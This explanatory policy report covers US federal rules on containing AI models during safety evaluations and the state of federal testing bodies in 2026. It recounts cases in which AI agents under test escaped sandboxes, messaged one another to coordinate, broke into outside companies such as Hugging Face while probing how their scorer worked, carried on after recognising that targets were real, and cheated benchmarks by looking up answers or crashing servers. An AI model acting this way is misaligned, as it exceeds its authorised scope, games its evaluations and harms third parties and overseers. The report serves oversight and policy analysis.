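# US federal rules on containing AI models during safety evaluations, and the state of federal testing frameworks at the end of 2026

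## What is containment during an AI safety evaluation, and what would count as a federal rule on it?

An AI safety evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, to find dangerous abilities or behaviour. Containment is the set of technical and organisational measures that keep the model from affecting outside systems during the test. Developers evaluate their own models, and outside firms and government institutes also test them. They concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general models of their time. In the summer of 2026, several models being evaluated reached real computer systems outside the test, and containment became an issue for the US federal government as well as for engineers. Federal agencies have since published advice on containment, but advice does not count as a rule. Some federal documents that look like containment rules concern something else, usually testing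 before release.

### How a test of hacking ability works

The usual format is a capture-the-flag exercise. Testers hide a short piece of text, the flag, in a computer network built for the test, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) began one such test on 25 July 2026. According to OpenAI's (2026) post on outside testing of its models, the prompt told the models to act as cybersecurity experts, compromise three connected simulated environments and bring back a final flag. The prompt also listed the networks in scope and several systems that were out of scope.

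A plain chatbot cannot do this because it only produces text, so the testers add software, called scaffolding, that gives the model tools. The model writes a command, such as one that scans a network for open connections. The scaffolding runs the command on a working machine and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. This loop can run for a long time without anyone approving each step. A model working this way is called an agent. The target network is a mock-up, but the commands are real and would work just as well on any other machine they reached.

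Nothing in the loop restricts the agent's commands to the mock-up. The agent is scored on finding the flag, and sometimes the quickest way to find it is to go outside the test. Hamin and Edelman, writing for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in late 2025, searched old test logs for cheating and found models that had looked up walkthroughs and answers on the internet. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, models succeeded by cheating in this way in at least 0.3% of the logs. The figure was 4.8% on an internal benchmark of software vulnerabilities, where models had crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. These shares are small, and looking up an answer does little damage, but the cases show that an agent can take a route its testers never intended if its tools allow it.

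### Why testers turn the safeguards down

A model sold to the public comes with safeguards. Its training makes it likely to refuse requests for help with an attack, and separate programs called classifiers block inputs and outputs that look dangerous. If testers leave these safeguards on, a low score is hard to interpret, because the model may be unable to break into the network or may have refused to try. The difference matters because a model that refused may still have the ability, which people could use once they find a way around the refusals.

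Testers therefore often remove the safeguards. In its July notice on the security incident at Hugging Face, a model-hosting company, OpenAI (2026) said it estimates a model's maximal cyber capabilities by testing it without the classifiers used in its products. Developers also "frequently" give government testers models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's announcement of 5 May 2026, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre within NIST, began as the AI Safety Institute and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" has been the administration's official term for AI since September 2026.

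The testers have taken a system that may be good at breaking into computers, removed much of what normally holds it back, given it tools and told it to break into something. Everyone else's protection now depends mostly on the test environment and partly on the model. The prompt can put systems off limits, and a well-trained model may respect those limits even without classifiers. OpenAI's list of remedies in July included better alignment (training a model to act as its operators intend) as well as tighter control of its infrastructure. But testers can't easily rely on a model to stop when they are trying to find out how far it can go.

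### What containment consists of

Engineers usually begin with a sandbox, a computing environment with little or no connection to anything else. The most detailed federal description of other containment measures is in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which NIST issued in October 2026 with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. *Key Practices* advises organisations to give an agent only the access its task requires, restrict its network connections to a list of approved addresses where possible, pass that traffic through a monitored gateway, and build a way to shut the agent down fast. It adds that security staff should expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. Organisations should also assess the risks before a run and start only when their leadership is satisfied, according to the lawyers' summary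 of the advice in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

A contained test can still have internet access. AISI deliberately left the internet on so that its agents could download tools and work under conditions closer to those of a human attacker, but it intended them to attack and interact with only the simulated networks. The testing firm Irregular, which also evaluates OpenAI's models, meant to isolate its exercises from the internet. OpenAI's own hacking benchmark allowed one narrow connection for installing software packages. Anyone drafting a rule would have to choose among these designs. A flat ban on internet access is easy to inspect, but it would outlaw AISI's kind of test and lose some of the realism that makes the results useful. The rule could instead require testers to prevent unauthorised effects on outside systems. That would allow AISI's kind of test,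 but inspectors would have the harder task of judging whether the precautions were adequate.

### Testing, reporting and containing are separate duties

A duty to test a model before release concerns what the developer or the government knows about it by release day. Under the federal testing framework of August 2026, the government asks companies to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. That request sets when an assessment takes place but does not by itself determine what the model can reach from the machine the assessors run it on.

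Reporting duties require companies to pass on information. In January 2024 the Biden administration was preparing to make AI companies report their safety tests under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defence (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). President Trump revoked the executive order behind that plan a year later. A company could have fully met such a requirement by reporting a test it had run in an insecure sandbox. Under incident reporting, a company notifies a government body after something has gone wrong, when containment may already have failed.

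The duty to contain a model applies while it runs, even if it is never released. One of the models in the Hugging Face incident was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a testing duty tied to release would not have covered it. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards have to cover risky non-public uses of advanced models as well as public releases. A testing duty without a containment duty may even add to the danger, since every extra test can be another run of a model with its safeguards lowered, sometimes on another organisation's computers.

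### The federal instruments, from strongest to weakest

Washington can act on AI developers through several kinds of document, and they differ a great deal in whom they bind.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Everyone within its terms, including private companies |
| Regulation | A federal agency, using power that Congress has delegated to it | Everyone within its terms, as far as the delegated power reaches |
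| Order to a single company | A federal agency, under powers it already has | The company that receives it |
| Executive order | The president | Federal agencies |
| Guidance | A federal agency | Nobody |
| Voluntary agreement | The government and one or more companies | At most the companies that sign, and only as far as the terms go |

A statute and a valid regulation have much the same effect on a developer, because the government can penalise a company that disobeys either. An order to a single company can be just as binding, but only on that company. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic said that the government had directed it to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. To comply, it switched both models off for all customers. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of US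 export controls against a particular frontier model. The order took effect quickly, but it concerned who could use the models and did not address containment during tests. It also placed no new duty on other developers.

ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that a recent executive order directs agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. Private companies don't have to follow that order, because an executive order reaches them indirectly, when the president tells an agency to use a power that Congress has already granted. The January 2024 reporting plan worked this way, and its binding force would have come from the Defense Production Act.

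The October practices are voluntary guidance, but the lawyers writing in National Law Review expect them to become the benchmark for judging whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably. If they are right, a lab that ignored the practices could be in a weaker position in a lawsuit after an accident. But their forecast is about courts and contracts, and the practices give no federal official the power to fine a lab whose sandbox falls short.

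The agreements rank lowest. CAISI's May announcement covered Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated earlier deals, so all five companies gave the centre access to models before release. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes these evaluations as voluntary. The agreements place no obligations on developers that have not signed. The August framework is also voluntary, and the White House had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September.

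### How an agency makes a regulation

A federal agency can issue regulations only if Congress has given it that power by statute. The agency first drafts a proposal. If the rule is significant, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews the draft, generally within 90 days, according to the *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025) from Harvard's environmental and energy law programme (EELP). The agency then publishes the proposal and its legal authority in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

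The agency then takes public comment. The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs the process, sets no fixed comment period. EELP cites an executive order that recommends at least 60 days, while an outline of the process from ATF, the federal firearms bureau, gives at least 30. The agency must consider the comments and respond to them in the final rule. OIRA also reviews the final draft, which may take only 45 days if it has already reviewed the rule. According to the Office of the Federal Register, the rule generally cannot take effect until 30 days after publication. Agencies can skip some of these steps for good cause, and Congress or the courts can overturn the rule.

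With both reviews at those lengths and a 60-day comment period, the waiting alone takes 225 days, or about seven and a half months, not counting time for drafting and for reading comments. The minimum is shorter. For a rule to be in force on 31 December 2026, an agency on the ordinary path had to publish the final text by 1 December. With 60 days for comment, it had to publish the proposal by 2 October, even if it answered every comment on the day the period closed.

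Public comment does not by itself turn a document into a regulation. NIST invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft about automated testing of language models, but NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* states that the aim is voluntary adoption, so the final version would still be guidance.

### Three conditions for a federal containment rule

A document counts as a binding federal containment rule if it meets three conditions:

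1. It is federal: Congress enacted it, or a federal agency issued it under power from Congress. A state law does not count, even if every large developer happens to fall under it.
2. It binds developers in general, by statute or regulation, under threat of penalty. This leaves out guidance, promises and orders to a single company.
3. It governs containment during testing, by requiring developers to keep a model under test from affecting systems outside the test. A duty to test, or to report, is not enough.

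This definition is strict because only a binding rule gives the government something to enforce when a company finds containment slow or expensive and decides to do less of it. Guidance might protect the public as well as a regulation would, but only if every laboratory followed it.

Three invented documents show how the conditions work. Suppose Congress passes a Frontier Model Testing Act that requires every developer to submit its most capable models to CAISI 60 days before release and hand over all its own test results, with a fine of a million dollars for each day of delay. The act is federal and binding, but it fails the third condition because a developer could comply fully while running its tests on a machine with an open internet connection.

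Suppose NIST publishes an 80-page Sandbox Standard for Agent Evaluations after two rounds of public comment. The standard covers containment thoroughly, specifying approved network addresses, gateways, shutdown switches and the drills for using them. It still fails the second condition because no developer has to follow it.

The last document is a one-paragraph regulation that the Commerce Department issues under a statute authorising rules on AI testing. It requires any developer that tests a frontier model with tools to prevent the model from acting on outside systems without permission, and to stop the run if it does. Violations carry a civil penalty. The text is vague about methods, and engineers would probably prefer the Sandbox Standard. The regulation still qualifies because it is federal, binds developers and governs containment during the test. If the department published the final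 text on 15 December 2026, it would ordinarily take effect on 14 January 2027.

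## Which failures in 2026 made containment a matter for the federal government?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems. By late September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had admitted that their models had also broken into outside companies during tests. None of the developers intended the break-ins. The OpenAI case was the largest and has the fullest public record.

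### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox with no direct internet access. According to its incident report of 26 August, 198 of the tasks have never been solved by any model, and some may be impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score. On 8 July some of them got past the controls and reached the public internet, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. They gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

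OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how the agents behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count roughly 1,200 agents that found a way to write to one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so most took no part.

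The two accounts differ on what the models were looking for. In July OpenAI wrote that the models had sought test solutions in Hugging Face's database. Wijk and colleagues think the models were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. The models had already found a way to produce correct answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built such a check.

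The more important fact for anyone drafting a rule is that agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and joined it anyway. Better instructions would have helped. In later experiments, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. But even at a hundredth of the original rate, some agents could still attack in a test with tens of thousands of them.

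The outside reviewers described the limits of their work. They spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. They say these tools are often unreliable. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the review's text, but the reviewers say nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They did not assess OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes.

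### The warnings before it

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. The dates come from OpenAI's own report. In late May, agents reached the internet during training, and at about the same time an OpenAI team noticed an agent with internet access it should not have had. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

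On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of a shared internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again through a different, previously unknown flaw.

OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. It says its incident response leaders did not yet understand what the messages between agents meant. The company received repeated alarms in June and early July, and each time its staff judged that testing could continue.

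### Who noticed, and when Washington knew

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous agent system had carried out the entire attack, but the company did not know which model had powered it. Hugging Face had also reported the incident to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems prompted an investigation, in which its staff discovered OpenAI's connection to the intrusion. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July, ten days after the break-in began.

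By the time OpenAI made contact about its agents, Hugging Face had already called the FBI, according to a person quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026). The FBI declined to comment, and OpenAI alleged "several inaccuracies" in the story without naming any. If the source is right, the federal government first heard of the incident from Hugging Face, as a crime by an unknown intruder. It could have learned whose models were responsible by 21 July at the latest, when that became public.

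On 28 July OpenAI said that its models had also used accounts on four other services during the attack. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reported that one victim was a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs.

On 31 July, Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, asked OpenAI for a briefing. In their letter, which House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) posted, they asked how rigorously OpenAI secures and monitors its test environments. Their footnotes cite press reports and OpenAI's posts.

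### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems, at three organisations in all. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic said the prompt had told the models they had no internet access when they did, and blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment. It found the cases on 24 July and notified the organisations on 27 July; the two it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. It went public on 30 July.

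In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data. In another, harmful software that a model published ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. The missing isolation fits that view, but it fits less well with the conduct of Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real and carried on each time. A newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic warns against reading a trend into three uncontrolled cases.

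Reuters (2026) reported that Meta confirmed its case on 5 August and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites a source who said the model, Muse Spark 1.1, made changes inside the victim's systems. Meta did not name the victim. Huo's *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (2026) called Meta's statement very brief and vague.

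Google took the longest to acknowledge an incident publicly after learning of it. According to a Wall Street Journal account quoted by the developer Willison (2026), Gemini models broke into three companies in May during a test that Irregular ran. Google knew by July but confirmed it only on 18 September, after the newspaper had asked. It said that the models had done the companies no harm and had stopped each intrusion when they found that the target was real.

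| Developer | Who ran the test | Misconfiguration blamed? | Who was affected | Delay before disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI | No; a previously unknown software flaw | Hugging Face, and accounts on four other services | 10 days from the break-in, 1 day from OpenAI's discovery |
| Anthropic | Anthropic, with Irregular | Yes | Three organisations | About three months from the earliest case, 6 days from discovery |
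| Meta | Irregular | Yes | One company | Unknown, because the date of the test is not public |
| Google | Irregular | No cause in the account that Willison quotes | Three companies; Google denies harm | About four months from the test, roughly two from discovery |

Irregular appears in three of the four rows. OpenAI has disclosed another case, in which a misconfigured Irregular test led an OpenAI model to exploit a real website. In Anthropic's case, the cause was a misunderstanding with Irregular, so the pattern does not prove that Irregular alone was at fault. But a federal rule would have to cover contractors' machines as well as developers'.

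Federal work on containment would need to cover government testers too. In AISI's July test, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 of 122 attempts, according to a paper that Willison quotes. The agents' attacks failed, and AISI knows of no real harm.

Willison cites a New York Times report in which two sources said that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department web form in October. All were incomplete, and the department processed none of them.

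### What federal law required at the time

In July 2026, no federal rule of the kind defined in the previous section required OpenAI to contain a model under test. The Biden-era reporting plan was gone, the agreements with CAISI were voluntary, and the federal guidance on containment did not appear until October.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking statute, punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without authorisation, but it sets no standards for a sandbox. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A prosecutor would have to show whose intention the agents had carried out. Civil liability, which applies only after the damage is done, may be easier to establish. According to Fortune (2026), it would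 probably fall on the company that created the agents.

It is less clear whether any existing federal duty required the four developers to report the incidents. Federal duties to report cyber incidents generally depend on a company's industry or on whether it is publicly traded, and they are written mainly for the organisation that is attacked. OpenAI did not fit these rules well. It was not publicly traded, and although agents had also compromised its research systems, the public most needed to know that its models had attacked someone else. Ogles and Ramirez cited no reporting duty and requested a briefing, which a company can decline.

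On 28 July, according to Axios, OpenAI was pressing for US government approval to release its most powerful model to the public. The government was focused on models that would go on sale, not on the research prototype behind most of the breach.

### Whether the companies corrected themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped work without a federal rule requiring it. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with the family of research models involved, although it found one more version running on 29 July. On 25 July it stopped training and using the model that had led the attack and models derived from it. Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, within hours of starting its review.

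OpenAI also extended its automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company estimates, now knowing what to look for, that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

The best evidence for self-correction is that one disclosure led to another. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had published a disclosure, and two organisations learned of break-ins they had missed. A penalty might have discouraged such disclosures. Wijk and colleagues worried that even a critical report could make developers less willing to invite outside investigators, and a fine would presumably deter them more.

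Other parts of the record, though, support government oversight. OpenAI had already fixed its environment and restarted once, on 7 July, but the fix lasted a day. Google kept quiet for about two months because it judged that nobody had been hurt. The companies also decide for themselves when a pause ends. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies AI agents, told Reuters that oversight has to come from government because it will not happen otherwise. He doubts that companies will spend much on burdensome security while they race one another. OpenAI acknowledged in July that its new controls would slow its research.

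### What a rule could have changed

The simplest argument for a rule comes from the misconfigured tests. Anthropic lists measures that could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely. They include checking every route to the internet before a test and watching the logs as it runs, and inspectors could verify that a developer had done both.

A rule about sandboxes would have done less at OpenAI, which already had a sandbox and whose agents escaped through a flaw that nobody knew of. A duty to stop testing and notify an agency once agents breach a boundary might have mattered more. It could have applied on 27 June, and again on 5 July, when OpenAI had found the compromise and was deciding how soon to resume. But it would have depended on staff recognising the breach, which they only partly did.

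AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), and researchers doubt that better security controls alone will prevent more incidents. A rule that simply forbade escapes could therefore stop the most informative tests, or penalise a lab that had taken every reasonable precaution. Requiring specified precautions instead would avoid both problems, but it would mean accepting that some models will get out.

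Some in the technology industry oppose AI controls in general. They argue that powerful Chinese models are available free, so controls would only hold back American firms (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). This argument is stronger against limits on what a model may do for its users than against a containment rule. A containment rule would leave American products as capable as before, though it could make testing them slower and more expensive.

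These cases are weak evidence of how often containment fails. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that figure comes from one company's search of its own records. According to The Decoder, METR has documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers, but that count includes faked results and actions against users' wishes as well as escapes. Some of the trouble also began before any evaluation, when OpenAI's agents first used the shared service to pass messages during training runs in May. A federal rule limited to safety evaluations would not have covered those runs.

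## Who in the federal government tests AI models, and with what means?

CAISSI, an office of about 30 people inside NIST, is responsible for most federal testing of advanced AI models. It has agreements with five American developers and helped write the October practices on containment. No developer has to obey the office. Since April 2026, it has lost two directors and much of its freedom to publish.

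### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

NIST established the office as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, following an executive order by President Biden. Its mission was to lead the government's work on AI safety and trust, including the evaluation of advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports that the institute had more than 200 partners, including universities, companies and foreign allies. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that it announced testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024.

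President Trump repealed Biden's order within hours of taking office in January 2025, but the institute kept operating. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised that they would no longer limit innovators.

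The statement gave the office six tasks:

- help to write guidance and voluntary standards
- make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for national security risks
- assess the capabilities of American and foreign AI systems
- look for back doors and other hidden behaviour in systems from adversary countries
- coordinate testing with other agencies
- represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of its technology

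The last task shows the change of direction most clearly, since an office founded to work on AI safety now had to argue against other countries' rules. Its daily work changed less. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the office's primary role as "more or less the same", which still included evaluating models, making agreements with companies and writing advice from within NIST.

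The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI additional work. According to Tom's Hardware, the plan directs the office to lead national security assessments of AI models. It also directs regulators to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI, which could give test results some legal weight when regulators, rather than CAISI, use them. The plan also directs CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points and to publish the results "as appropriate".

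The office's present name comes from the late September 2026 order that made "super intelligence" the official term. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, the order defines super intelligence as the same technologies that federal law already calls artificial intelligence. The office's own web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists the six tasks of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The office has had three names in three years, and has not had the power to give developers orders under any of them.

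### How the testing works

The developers in the programme are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Meta, whose model broke into another company during a test, was not among them in May. According to NIST's announcement that month, the agreements let the government evaluate models before and after public release and do related research. They also allow testing in classified environments. NIST set out no terms on containment in the announcement, although developers often hand over models with their safeguards lowered.

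CAISI concentrates on what its mandate calls "demonstrable risks", and names three: cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Officials from elsewhere in the government can join an evaluation. Many come through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes and that regularly gives it feedback. This arrangement makes sense because CAISI is small and can't employ specialists in every kind of weapon. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told CNN that only the government can properly measure whether a model knows classified information and might leak it.

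By 5 May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST. The figure is hard to interpret because it combines tests before and after release, and NIST gives no breakdown by company, risk or depth. A week of automated questions and a month of attempted break-ins would each count as one evaluation. The figure does show that the agreements are being used and that companies have been willing to submit models before release.

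### What follows a bad result

If a test goes badly, CAISI can tell the developer and the rest of the government. NIST says that sharing information under the agreements drives "voluntary product improvements", so the developer decides whether to make them. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an analysis from July 2026, says that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally obliged to listen to CAISI.

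In June, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISSI, part of the same department, seems to have tested the technology only days earlier, and its director reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But according to Transformer, the decision came out of a contest for influence among people close to the president, and the evaluations seem to have had little effect on it. The government can act against a model it considers dangerous, but in this case it acted through another part of the department, under a different law, and without any published standard that linked a test result to a consequence.

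Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. She also doubts CAISI's independence, because it depends on the companies' consent and describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government. However, relying on consent may give CAISI more access. If it had the power to punish companies, they might give it fewer unreleased models, or only models with their safeguards intact, and it would learn less.

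Outsiders can't easily check whether private advice improves the models. Transformer notes that the safety reports for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable credit Britain's AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISSI with none. That looks bad for the American office, but companies choose what to include in these reports, and CAISSI may have given them findings they left out.

The agreements also cover only the companies that sign them. In July 2026 CAISSI and AISI jointly evaluated Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its safeguards did not keep it from attempting offensive cyber operations. In August the model escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet, according to a letter by Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, meaning Moonshot publishes the files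 and anyone can run it. CAISSI could warn people about the model, but it had no agreement under which to ask Moonshot for a fix, and whoever ran the August test did not have to explain the escape to CAISSI.

### Money and staff

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer puts CAISI's funds for the year at about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. Comparisons with Britain's AISI differ for the same reason. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), calculates that $10 million is about an eighth of AISI's budget, while Transformer says AISI has almost six times as much as CAISI. Both figures imply a British budget of about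 $80 million to $90 million. AISI also has about three times as many staff as CAISI.

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing in July that CAISSI "can certainly benefit from more resources". He explained that people who can test AI models could easily earn more at the companies that build them, and said he wanted an organisation that could attract them for a tour of duty. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said at the same hearing that CAISSI would eventually need closer to $100 million a year.

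The office has only 30 people, but Transformer reports that many people think it has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, and names Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI. In an office this small, one departure can matter a good deal. By late August, Gold described Christiano as CAISSI's former senior technical adviser in *‘It feels like early COVID’*, a CNN report on the politics of AI oversight.

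### Directors who left and reports that stopped

In April 2026 the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, four days after he started as CAISSI's director. Officials were reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Burns had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. According to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, the Commerce Department gave no reason. Raman, who runs NIST, also became CAISSI's acting director. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* counts Fall as the third testing chief the administration had lost in about a year. Raman was still acting director on 8 November, when the ABC News story appeared.

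The trouble with publishing began in May, when NIST announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, then removed the announcement from its website a few days later. Gold's sources say the White House asked for the removal because the notice would conflict with an executive order the president was planning. The text is still available in NIST's email bulletin. The agreements seem to have continued, since press reports in August still described all five companies as working with CAISI.

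In June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISSI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the new order, which gives the National Security Agency a large part in classified testing. The Wall Street Journal reported this in a story that Hindustan Times also ran, as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The Journal's sources said that CAISSI was still testing models and working with other agencies. Gold later heard that even meetings between agencies had been off limits. If so, the instruction would have hampered the joint work that CAISSI's tests partly rely on.

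Members of both parties objected. Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the White House on 26 June to let CAISSI publish where possible, arguing that open findings help researchers and deter businesses from using unsafe Chinese models. He accepted that the NSA's expertise was valuable and wanted it to work with CAISSI. Khanna wrote to Lutnick on 13 August. He asked why CAISSI had removed the notice about its agreements and what justified the block on its reports, but his main complaint was that its latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, which the Action Plan had directed it to evaluate.

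Two assessments of foreign models have been published since the halt was first reported in June. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out in July, and NIST has also published one of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, a week after the first reports. NIST's news list from mid-November shows no comparable report on an American model. Secrecy may be defensible when an assessment would show attackers which model to use and for what. But the summer's incidents became public through the companies and their victims, and the federal tester said little publicly about any of them until it issued guidance in October.

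### Closer to the White House

On 12 October Reuters, citing the news site The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, whom Lutnick had invited to help manage the office six months earlier. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The ABC News story of 8 November describes a looser arrangement, citing two former officials who said the administration had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions, so it is unclear how much of the October plan has gone ahead.

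Critics fear that political appointees will soften or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the AP she hoped to see nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such institutions. Toh, cited earlier on non-public uses of AI, sees a wider move to treat model safety as a national security matter that the executive branch handles in secret. In the full AP story, which the Mexican broadcaster N+ carried in Spanish, he says officials should explain and justify these decisions to the public, and that this "isn't happening".

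Others think the move could help, because an office closer to the president might gain prominence and perhaps money. The export control episode supports the idea that it would gain prominence, since the people who settled the matter were close to the president and CAISSI was not. More money is less certain. Congress sets the office's budget, and a new reporting line doesn't change it.

The fear that CAISSI will lose its independence has more evidence behind it, but much of that evidence predates the move. The White House removed a director, had an announcement deleted and stopped the reports while CAISSI still answered to the Commerce Department in the usual way. Being part of NIST gave it little protection then, so it may have less independence to lose than the critics suggest. Closeness to particular officials doesn't last either. In November the administration replaced Cairncross with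 Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*.

### Could CAISSI write or police a containment standard?

It could write one. Guidance and voluntary standards are the first task in its mandate, and the October practices show that it can produce advice on containment within months of an incident. It has also researched how agents cheat in tests. It could also add containment terms to its agreements, which would cover three of the four developers whose models broke into outside systems, if those companies accepted the terms. The mandate also allows agreements with evaluators, so a testing firm such as Irregular could sign one.

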